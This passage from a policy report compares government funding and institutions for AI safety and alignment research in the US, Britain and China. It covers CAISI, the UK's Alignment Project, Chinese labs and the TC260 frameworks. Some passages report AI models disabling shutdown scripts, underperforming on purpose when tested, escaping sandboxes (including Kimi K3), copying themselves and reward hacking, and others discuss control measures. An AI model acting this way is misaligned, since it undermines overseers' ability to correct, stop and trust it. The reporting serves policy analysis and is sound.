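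Appropriators in both chambers have resisted paying for the computers through reconciliation, but MeriTalk reports no objection from them to the purchase itself. The House Appropriations Committee called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated" and argued that recurring purchases belong in annual bills. The Senate committee's defence bill would move nearly $69 billion of the requests into ordinary appropriations. MeriTalk names missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions as priorities that would gain from this, but not AI infrastructure. The $46 billion AI request would take up two-thirds of the $69 billion, so most of the AI money probably remains in the reconciliation package. If Republicans do not pass that package before the new Congress sits in January, the request will depend on a Democratic majority.

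The computers could still be useful for alignment research, which needs computing power to run experiments. Reserving 1% of the capacity for it would let researchers use equipment worth $460 million, about 46 times CAISI's annual budget. The reported request does not reserve any. DARPA works on the reliability of AI separately, and nothing links its budget to the new infrastructure.

### Is CAISI's budget really 0.02% of the Pentagon's?

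CAISI's $10 million is about 0.02% of the Pentagon's $46 billion, but the comparison is misleading. CAISI's money is a yearly budget that Congress has approved, mostly for staff and tests. The Pentagon's is a single request for equipment that would last for years, and Congress may refuse it. The table adjusts for these differences one at a time, assuming that the equipment lasts five years.

| CAISI's budget | Compared with | Ratio |
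|---|---|---|
| $10 million (approved, 2026) | $46 billion (the whole infrastructure request) | 0.02% |
| $27 million (requested, 2027) | $46 billion (the whole infrastructure request) | 0.06% |
| $27 million (requested, 2027) | $9.2 billion (one year's share of the infrastructure) | 0.3% |
| $27 million (requested, 2027) | $1.3 billion (the Pentagon's planned Genesis spending, 2027) | 2% |

The last row is the fairest comparison, because both sums would pay mostly for research and related work in the same year. Its ratio of 2% is about a hundred times the first row's, but even that overstates the weight of alignment research, because CAISI mostly does testing. None of the rows measures safety's share of research labour, because they compare only money.

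### Could either become an AGI project?

Neither effort is an AGI project today. The Genesis Mission's stated purpose is to apply AI to science. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* describes the mission's agents as "built atop the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry", which the laboratories adapt with their own data. In one demonstration, ModCon's researchers used Llama 3.3, which Meta released in 2024. IFP points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, whereas the Genesis Mission has 26, and that industry spends far more on computing than the government can.

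Some of the mission's language suggests a greater ambition. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's page *Genesis Mission* lists "Frontier-class AI models and autonomous agents" as the first of five pillars. Argonne National Laboratory's *ModCon* refers to "self-improving AI models", a phrase that elsewhere can mean AI systems that design their successors. In *ModCon* it means only that software compares a model's predictions with new experimental data, detects when the two have drifted apart, and retrains the model, which stays confined to its own subject.

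A project built to apply AI could also start developing it, most easily through its agents. An agent that can form hypotheses, write code and run simulations for physicists could do much the same for machine-learning researchers, whose experiments are programs. Trump's order already calls for the mission to accelerate "AI development" as well as the use of AI, and the platform must be able to support large-scale training.

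Officials could also come to want their own model. Genesis includes the design of nuclear weapon components, and the Pentagon has already fought with Anthropic over the uses the company forbids. An agency that depends on a private model for such work has a reason to replace it with one that no supplier can restrict or withdraw, and government-owned data centres would give it the means to do so.

Funding and hiring are both obstacles. The administration requested $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for a new Energy Department office that would support Genesis and build AI supercomputers, but the responsible House subcommittee left the request out of its bill, according to IFP. The laboratories would also have to compete for people who can train frontier models with companies that pay much more.

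If the change came, the order would not automatically increase the safety work. The security rules protect the models from theft and misuse by outsiders. ModCon's safety team would have to switch from checking scientific models to testing systems that might deceive their testers, which is harder.

The change would not need a new executive order, though. The Energy Secretary must review the list of challenges every year, in consultation with the president's science adviser, and could propose adding the development of general-purpose AI. The secretary could also propose adding alignment, which would give alignment researchers a claim on the platform's computers and later rounds of awards.

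## What happened to AI safety research in Britain and other countries when governments called it security?

Funding for British alignment research increased after ministers renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Five months later the institute opened a grant fund for alignment research, which grew to £27 million (about $36 million). That is more than the US government has spent on alignment since 2023 by the strict count, although companies and charities supplied part of the British total. The new name probably did not cause the increase, since Britain was already spending far more on its institute than the US was on its own, and the British institute's planned budget fell slightly after the change.

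### From safety to security

Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a taskforce for which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had announced £100 million, according to UKAuthority's *UK Government plans to set up AI Safety Institute*. Sunak announced the institute on 26 October 2023, a week before Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety. It could test AI systems but had no power to regulate them. Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* lists the four risks it set out to study: misuse, effects on society, the safety and security of the systems themselves, and loss of control. A minister was already making a Cold War comparison in the foreword to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity", after the Soviet satellite that shocked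 Americans in 1957.

Peter Kyle, then the science secretary in the Labour government that followed, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement to Parliament, he said that the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and that a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, which other parts of his department would handle. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle wrote that AI systems had clearly improved over the previous 18 months at the skills that matter most to national security.

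Kyle kept loss of control within the institute's remit. Citing the report by Bengio and colleagues, he told Parliament that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with it.

He presented all this as a better label for what the institute had always done, which is only partly true. AI's effects on society had been one of its four founding subjects, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, had joined to lead that work. After the renaming, the institute kept two narrower parts of it, studying how AI might manipulate people and how society can withstand the spread of AI. The AI Security Institute's current risk areas also include cyber misuse, dangerous science, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, which covers AI that takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight.

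The institute added more technical work on making AI systems safe. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* reports that the research agenda it published in May 2025 put increasing emphasis on safeguards, alignment and control. The institute's alignment team explained its part of the agenda in a LessWrong post. The team studies AI systems that pursue a harmful course on their own, outside human control, and it believes that no known technical safeguard will stay reliable past AGI. It planned to write rough safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and look for the steps that nobody can yet justify. It expected to restate many of these gaps as well-defined problems in established fields such as theoretical computer science, so that researchers in those fields could work on them without first becoming specialists in AI safety.

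### The Alignment Project

Following that plan, the institute launched a grant fund called the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million and gave researchers six weeks to apply. Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million, and the project could also offer computing credits and advice from the institute's alignment team.

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By the time it announced the awards in February 2026, new partners had added £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

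Three of the projects show how far the fund reached beyond computer science:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and the checker is trained to have as little agency as possible.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. One of their subjects is how the choice of what an AI system remembers or forgets affects its behaviour.
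- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. If it works at scale, developers could better predict what kind of model their training will produce.

These are alignment research in the strict sense, and none has an obvious military use. The institute had also launched a £5 million fund with a plainer security purpose. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes grants of up to £200,000 for subjects such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems. The alignment fund ended up more than five times as large.

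The funder still turned away work it had judged promising. The average grant was about £450,000, so funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals would have cost roughly £18 million more. Some of them presumably failed on quality at the final stage, but money probably limited this round as much as the supply of researchers did. At a full cost of £150,000 per researcher-year, which is a guess, £27 million pays for about 180 researcher-years.

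The British public share of the money is unclear. Two public research funders, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, contributed alongside the institute. So did Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several philanthropic funds. Neither the institute's announcement nor the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* breaks down the total. Excluding OpenAI's share, at most about £21 million can have come from the British government. The institute also tests models from some of the companies that helped pay for the grants, which is awkward even though the money goes to outside researchers.

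The government promised a second round for summer 2026. By August the institute had closed applications and said on the project's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The fund faced a gap of at least a year despite its security framing.

### The institute's budget and staff

DSIT (2025) allotted the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, to "maintain current operations". An opinion piece in Mint reports that the institute received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, but the £240 million is its total budget for the four years from 2026/27.

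That is a cut of 9% in cash. With inflation at 2% a year, it would be about 16% in real terms by 2029/30. Over the same period the department planned to raise UKRI's annual budget by 13% in cash, so the institute did worse than ordinary science in the first multi-year settlement after the renaming. UKRI has earmarked £1.6 billion for AI over the four years, according to its *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, which is nearly seven times the institute's allocation.

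The AI Safety Institute's staff grew anyway. Early in 2024 it had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of that year. By June 2026, as the AI Security Institute, it had more than 100 in a total staff of about 200, according to its job advertisement *Director AISI*. It has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the department's annual report, DSIT (2026).

According to the advertisement, the institute's director leads on policy, operations and relations with the national security agencies, while a chief research officer of equal rank sets the scientific direction. The interim director at the time came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The chief research officer's equal rank gives alignment researchers a senior defender if the security agencies ask for other work, but the research depends on operations that the director controls.

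A large increase came only in October 2026, when the Chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for the institute. If the money covers the three financial years from 2027/28, the institute's annual budget would reach £100 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the money's purpose as testing, research and technical standards, and does not mention alignment. The institute could spend some of the money on another round of alignment grants. Funding the 41 rejected proposals would have taken 15% of it.

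Most of the new money went to biosecurity and cyber defence. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade association for British technology companies, counts £415 million for AI security, of which £120 million (29%) is for the institute. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. Of the new bodies, this unit comes closest to addressing loss of control, but it will deal with failures after they happen.

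### Comparing the two renamings

The US government removed "safety" from its institute's name in June 2025, four months after Britain did. The new name, CAISI, does not include "security", but Lutnick's instructions also directed the institute towards cyberattacks and weapons. Britain's £66 million a year is nearly nine times CAISI's $10 million, though its economy is about an eighth of the size.

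The gap between British and American funding predates the renaming of either institute. Britain had announced £100 million for its taskforce in 2023, before the American institute existed. After the renamings the two budgets followed similar paths, with Britain's due to fall slightly and America's flat in cash terms. Both governments sought large increases only in 2026, and Trump's request for CAISI still needs Congress's approval. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report, describes the British increase alongside security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing. Those incidents explain the timing better than the new name, which the institute had already used for 20 months. techUK had also lobbied for the money.

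The two governments differ in other ways that could account for what happened to alignment research:

- Kyle's definition of security included danger from the models themselves. Lutnick's covered risks he considered demonstrable, which makes it harder to justify research on systems that do not exist yet.
- A British government with a majority in the Commons can plan an institute's budget for four years, while CAISI depends on Congress every year.
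- Britain has less of a race to win. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its owner is American, and no British-owned company is competing for the lead. For a country in that position, testing other people's models and funding research on them is a way to gain influence.

The last difference, in what "security" means, matters most for the wider argument. In Munich, Kyle used the word mainly to mean protecting the public from a dangerous technology, while in Washington it also means staying ahead of China. Only the second meaning gives a government a reason to see safety work as a delay, so Britain's experience is weak evidence about what a government would do if it believed it was in a close race.

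The British case counts against the claim that alignment research always suffers once officials call it security. The institute increased its alignment work under the new name and funded the kind of research that people worried about superintelligence want. Nobody can say whether it would have done more under the old name. The criminal misuse team needs staff who might have worked on other problems, and the fund's second round did not open as promised. But a security ministry may listen to an institute with close ties to GCHQ when it would ignore one known for its work on bias.

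### Canada, Australia and state model projects

Canada and Australia also put public money into the Alignment Project. Canada's AI Safety Institute contributed up to $1 million (presumably Canadian) to support researchers in Canada, according to CIFAR (2025), the research organisation that handled the money. Australia's institute joined in February 2026, but the British announcements do not include the amount it contributed.

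The European Union, Japan and South Korea also have public bodies that work on AI safety, but none of them is among the Alignment Project's listed funders. Their overall budgets would not show how much they spend on alignment, because those budgets also cover testing, standards or regulation. The same is true of the British figures in the table, except the Alignment Project's.

| Country and item | Year | Amount | Alignment only? | Source |
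|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AI Security Institute | 2025/26 | £66 million | No | DSIT |
| Britain: AI Security Institute, planned | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year | No | DSIT |
| Britain: AI Security Institute, extra money | announced 2026 | £120 million | No | HM Treasury |
| Britain and partners: Alignment Project | 2025 to 2026 | £27 million, partly private | Yes | AI Security Institute |
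| Canada: contribution to the Alignment Project | 2025 | up to $1 million | Yes | CIFAR |

Britain has no state-run project to build frontier AI models, and it has not tied its safety money to any state-run model project. Its nearest equivalent is the Sovereign AI Unit, set up in November 2025 with up to £500 million to back British AI companies. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists the unit and the AI Security Institute as separate items in the same settlement, with up to twice as much money for the unit. The October 2026 Budget added £140 million for sovereign AI, slightly more than it gave the institute.

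The AI Security Institute has priority access to the British government's AI Research Resource and its planned exascale supercomputers, which together represent more than £1.5 billion of computing power. Priority access does not guarantee a fixed number of hours, as a reserved share would, but it is more than the reported plans for the Pentagon's data centres offer safety researchers. If Britain ever trained a frontier model on the government's computers, its alignment researchers would already have the right to use them.

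## Who does AI safety research for the Chinese state, and with what resources?

State-backed laboratories, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a few universities do most of China's state-funded AI safety research. Their money comes from central science agencies and the city governments of Beijing and Shanghai. None of them appears to publish how much of its budget, staff or computing power goes to safety, so a national total would be guesswork. Officials have published far more about what they expect of AI companies, which since 2024 has included guarding against loss of control.

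The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so officials didn't have to rename anything when their attention turned to security. A single report on AI *anquan* may cover data leaks, banned political content, hacking and loss of control. Most translators pick one English word, but the newsletter ChinAI keeps both in its translation of one such report, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Most of the money in a Chinese figure for "AI safety" may therefore go to firewalls and content filters.

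### A network with its office at Tsinghua

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's official counterpart to the British and American institutes. Leading Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter issue from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore.

The association is better described as a network, which is what its Chinese name means, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out. Its launch gave existing researchers a common name but added no new ones. Tsinghua University in Beijing supplies its address, phone number and many of its leading staff. Other members, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, keep their own work and budgets. Before the launch, IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*,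 a study by an American think tank, had identified most of the members as government-linked bodies doing work similar to that of foreign AI safety institutes.

The timing suggests a diplomatic purpose. Countries with safety institutes had formed an international network that left China out, and DigiChina, a Stanford University project, presents the association in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) as China's way to join the international discussion. Prominent Chinese experts also wanted the association. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) credit them with creating it and expect it to face substantial challenges at home.

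So far the association has been most visible at conferences. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. An official who wanted a model tested would probably turn to one of the association's members, most likely the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that companies can register to have their models assessed. Some of CAICT's earlier tests concerned reliability more than danger. In its 2025 report, all fifteen models gave made-up answers more than 10% of the time. In 2026 a state-backed benchmark widened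 its scope to frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China.

### Laboratories, institutes and universities

Shanghai AI Laboratory, founded in 2020 with the city government's backing, does more safety work than any other state laboratory that trains large models. It develops its own model series, InternLM, so unlike Britain's institute it has to divide its staff between building systems and making them safe.

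Zhou Bowen, its director, has proposed a rule for that division, which he calls the AI-45° Law. On a graph of safety against capability, a system's development should roughly follow the diagonal. Safety may lag behind capability for a while, but should not stay behind. Zhou thinks it should not stay ahead either, because that would hold back useful applications.

His rule requires safety to keep pace with capability but doesn't set the share of research labour that should go to safety. If each step in safety took a tenth as much labour as a step in capability, a laboratory that kept to the diagonal would devote about 9% of its research labour to safety. If each step took twice as much, it would have to devote two-thirds. Nobody has a good way of measuring the steps, so a laboratory could claim to be on the diagonal with almost any share of its labour on safety.

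In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, with yellow lines that call for extra precautions and red lines that no model should cross. The laboratory's researchers then tested models for skills such as cyberattack, manipulation, deception and self-replication. They found that some had crossed a yellow line and none had crossed a red one, but that result is now old. In August 2026 Concordia reported that risk indices on its own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold, according to the front page of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

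The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a nonprofit that the city government and the science ministry helped set up in 2018. It builds models and has contributed to safety partly by bringing people together. In March 2024 it co-hosted a meeting at which Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines for AI, including that systems should not replicate themselves without human approval or deceive their developers.

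Two other bodies in Beijing, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a key laboratory for safe AI and "superalignment" (the alignment of systems more capable than people), have the same leading scientist, Zeng Yi. He also runs a research group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and he addressed the UN Security Council on AI in 2023. His groups test how easily users can bypass models' safeguards through prompts, and study how people and far more capable systems might adapt to each other's values over time. Adding up the staff of these institutes could count the same scientists two or three times.

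Universities do much of the remaining work. AI Frontiers describes Tsinghua as a top producer of safety-related research. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024 that an open model from Meta and another from Alibaba could each set up a running copy of itself without human help, in five and nine of ten attempts respectively. The researchers had told the models to do this and given them the tools, so the experiment did not test whether the models would copy themselves unprompted. Still, a model that can copy itself to another machine can keep running after the original is switched off.

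| Institution | Tie to the state | Main safety work |
|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Network of state-linked bodies, based at Tsinghua | Conferences, representing China abroad |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Backed by Shanghai's government | Risk framework, tests of frontier models |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Backed by Beijing's government and the science ministry | International meetings, some technical research |
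| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Backed by Beijing's government | Tests of safeguards, long-term alignment |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Central government body | Research by Zeng's group and others |
| CAICT | Industry ministry think tank | Benchmarks and company assessments |
| Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan universities | State universities | Training methods, self-replication tests, policy |

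All of these groups are short of computing power. Chinese companies still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which they reach through partners abroad, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Adapting models to Chinese chips takes engineers' time. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking many of them together, 8,192 in the system it showed in Shanghai, but this helps more with training than with running finished models cheaply. It therefore helps safety testers less, since they mostly run finished models many thousands of times. Asia Society reports that the shortage limits testing at companies. University groups are presumably worse off.

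### How the money arrives

A Chinese professor who wants to study alignment would normally apply first to the National Natural Science Foundation of China, roughly equivalent to America's NSF. Much of the foundation's new AI money is for using AI in other sciences. The University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) describes a call for projects that apply generative AI to fields such as fusion energy and biomanufacturing. Individual grants are fairly modest, and policymakers hope the work could eventually lead towards AGI. The call's subjects are much like those of the Genesis Mission.

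Larger sums come through national programmes that the science ministry oversees. One of them, the major programme on next-generation AI, invited applications in 2026. Under the rules in NYU Shanghai's notice to its researchers, *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”*, a scientist can lead only a limited number of state projects at a time. Administrators also check applicants against the foundation's lists. The rules make exceptions for two cooperative research programmes when the central government contributes no more than 4 million yuan, or a little under $600,000.

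These limits stop a few famous professors from collecting all the grants, but they also make it harder to expand a small field quickly. A senior alignment researcher who joins one of the large programmes may have to pass up another grant, so the state would need more researchers as well as more money.

City governments, by contrast, support whole institutes. This gives directors like Zhou more freedom than a project grant would, and probably explains why so much of the research is in Beijing and Shanghai. But the city's other aims for the institute, which usually include growing the local AI industry, can also affect its safety teams.

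The largest sums are for industry. In January 2025, state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan (more than $8 billion) to buy stakes in companies. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan that aims for more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan also called for better safety but set no numerical target for it.

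The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, follows the same order of priorities. In its recommendations for the plan, adopted in October 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee called first for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology, a larger supply of computing power and data, and a leading position in the industrial use of AI. It then called for stronger AI governance through laws, policies, standards for use and ethical principles, and listed AI among the new fields in which the state should build up its national security capacity. Alignment research could fit under governance or national security, but no one is required to include it in either.

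### Counting papers

The number of papers is the best available measure of this research, because there are no budgets to add up. Concordia AI reported in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that Chinese researchers had published an average of nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months. It identified 11 key research groups that had written a substantial portion of them.

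Concordia's count of papers covers more than alignment research. It includes work on the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, on "unlearning", which removes dangerous knowledge from a trained model, and on testing whether models seek power or show signs of self-awareness. Concordia judges which papers concern frontier systems, and a brief technical note counts as much as a major result. Concordia also promotes the field it measures, though its reports have been candid about weak spots.

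Fifteen papers a month is 180 a year. If each took one researcher-year at a full cost of 500,000 yuan (both guesses), the research used about 180 researcher-years and 90 million yuan, or $13 million, a year. By a strict count, American federal spending on alignment is about $7 million a year. The Chinese estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and it includes papers that companies paid for. Still, it suggests that the Chinese state's contribution in 2024 was of the same order of magnitude as Washington's, and that both were tiny. Spread over ten years, the industrial fund alone would come to 6 billion yuan a year, about 67 times the estimate for the safety papers.

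The field has since grown, at least in the subjects it covers. Later issues of Concordia's newsletter describe Chinese papers on deception by AI systems, measuring the risk that agents copy themselves, and interpretability. These subjects are much closer to Western alignment research than the early work on harmful answers was. Concordia published a new edition of its survey in July 2026.

### What a company must do before a launch

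Since August 2023, companies in China have had to register generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering them to the public if the services could influence public opinion. By early 2025 the CAC had registered more than 300. In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) describes this as a constantly evolving system of compulsory registration and testing, and thinks it has not dramatically slowed innovation.

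To register a model, a company must meet technical requirements from 2024 that list 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". The company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and another of questions that the model should refuse. The model passes if it refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Sheehan notes that regulators wrote the early rules to protect existing controls on information, and later extended them to the labelling of AI-generated content, companion chatbots and AI agents. Even the first national standards on AI security, finalised in 2025, dealt with current harms and not frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China.

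The registration rule covers services for the public, so a company that trains a model and uses it only internally does not have to register it. This gap matters for loss of control. If a Chinese company's agents attacked an outside firm during an internal test, as OpenAI's did, the company would have broken laws against hacking, but it would not have had to show the regulator the model beforehand.

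### Is content control a kind of alignment?

By the narrow definition, it is, because a Chinese developer that wants to keep its licence intends the model to avoid banned subjects. The methods are the same as well. In 2023 a group at Peking University, one of China's best-known alignment teams, published a technique called Safe RLHF, which shows how close the two can be. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The Peking researchers asked people to judge helpfulness and harm separately, and trained one scoring model on each kind of judgement. They then trained the chatbot to solve

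maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where R is the helpfulness score of an answer, C is its harm score, E means the average over many conversations, and d is the most harm the developer will tolerate. During training, an automatic penalty for harm rises whenever the average exceeds d and falls when it drops below. This avoids a weakness of ordinary RLHF, in which a single score has to trade the two off at a fixed rate.

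The mathematics of training a model to refuse requests is the same whether people label instructions for making nerve gas or accounts of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square as harmful. Work on content control therefore gives Chinese companies engineers, data and methods they could use for other safety problems.

The refusal test in China's registration rules is much less help with loss of control. A regulator asks a forbidden question and marks the answer right or wrong, which doesn't work if a model behaves well because it has worked out that someone is testing it. Dealing with such a model takes interpretability, experiments on deception, or ways of limiting what an untrusted system can do, and a company can score 95% on the refusal test without doing any of them. So the registration rules have probably increased the labour that Chinese developers put into safety in the broad sense,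 but they give little reason to expect more research on whether people could keep control of a much more capable system.

### Loss of control in the official documents

China's regulators first wrote about the risk of losing control of AI in September 2024, when TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, published the first AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the framework warned that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control.

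On 25 April 2025 Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Communist Party's Politburo, the two dozen officials who run the country. According to the official account, he focused mainly on self-reliance in chips and software and on putting AI to practical use. He also called the technology's risks unprecedented and asked for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. At the Shanghai conference that July, the session's lecturer, the engineer Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, warned about loss of control. Such sessions do not allocate money, but officials take what Xi says in them as direction.

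The second edition of the framework, published in September 2025, now described a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in AI's intelligence, followed by the same grab for resources and power, and added a principle on preventing loss of control. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, repeats Xi's list of monitoring, warning and response systems almost word for word. The China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a technical centre of the CAC, worked on the text with other research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of its release.

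The third edition is the most specific on alignment. It lists insufficient safety alignment during training as one reason models fail to absorb safety rules. It warns that a model pursuing a goal may break rules, take system permissions without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. A boxed example describes models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, underperformed on purpose after noticing a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. The last of these closely matches the attack on Hugging Face. The edition also notes that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and says people should watch whether its speed and direction go beyond human control.

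But the same document calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) and makes preventing risks the starting point and aim of governance. It also lists foreign export controls among the safety risks because they threaten the supply of chips and software, and on that basis a subsidy for a Chinese chip factory would count as spending on AI *anquan*.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the framework's second edition was not binding but might preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likewise described the CAC as holding back from new laws and keeping its influence through yearly updates. AI Safety in China reported that a new clause on AI in the Cybersecurity Law added no legal duties, and it found only a brief reference to frontier risks in new emergency response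 guidelines.

Regulators have gone further on AI agents. In spring 2026 the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" with public advice on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. A standards body then published a 90-page report on agent safety that identified 11 threats and proposed eight standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

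In May the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour, and that users should keep the final say over decisions. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, believes would be the first in the world.

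This is a narrower idea of losing control than the one in the frameworks. It concerns today's agents deleting the wrong files or attacking the wrong server, and companies can meet the duty largely with permissions, logs and off switches. These measures are useful, and some count as control research, but they do not require a developer to find out what goals a model has.

### What Chinese developers have done

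Companies have also made voluntary safety commitments, though through an alliance with ties to the state. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance, promising to test their models for dangerous abilities and to be more open about their safety work. CSET's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* reports that a group of institutions led by the state's economic planning agency founded the alliance in 2017. DeepSeek did not join a second round in 2025, and the Chinese companies that signed the international commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit had not fulfilled them, AI Frontiers found. Those commitments included publishing their thresholds for unacceptable risk and what they would do if a model reached them.

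Asia Society's account of the 2026 conference in Shanghai helps explain this. Chinese laboratories tend to treat safety as compliance, and regulators focus on content. A company in that position staffs its safety team to pass the regulator's tests. If it has few chips, any experiment the regulator has not asked for uses computing power it needs to keep up with American rivals.

There were signs of change during 2026. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, noted with approval that Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have both discussed AGI in public with an emphasis on safety evaluation. In September and October, Concordia's newsletter covered a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking (when an agent finds a way to score well without doing the task) and limits on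 using Moonshot's Kimi models for cyberattacks. DeepSeek's work is alignment research, while the others are closer to protection against misuse.

State pressure may have contributed to this, but events may have too. In August, Kimi K3 escaped a sandbox during testing by Britain's AI Security Institute. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for vigilance about frontier models that bypass test environments and attack real systems.

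Concordia reported in May 2026 that models' safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. Beijing's rules on misuse would produce this kind of pattern, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because Concordia's platform also tests foreign models. American companies, which face no such rules, also seem to have found misuse the easier problem.

### How serious is Beijing?

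Optimists point to Xi's own statement, at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, that AI should always remain under human control. One of the Party's seven most senior leaders had warned against unrestrained AI competition at Davos the year before. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar evidence, and MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has little reason to flatter any government that builds AI. The Party has also spent decades making sure that no organisation in China escapes its control, and it is unlikely to welcome a machine that might.

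The state also has some power over companies. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees a willingness to slow down model releases, which she attributes to Beijing's view of AI as a contest, lasting a decade or more, over whose systems the developing world will use. A government that expects such a long contest can accept a few months' delay for safety more easily than one that expects a winner next year. If she is right, this matters a good deal for the usual argument that each side in a race cuts safety work because it thinks it has no time.

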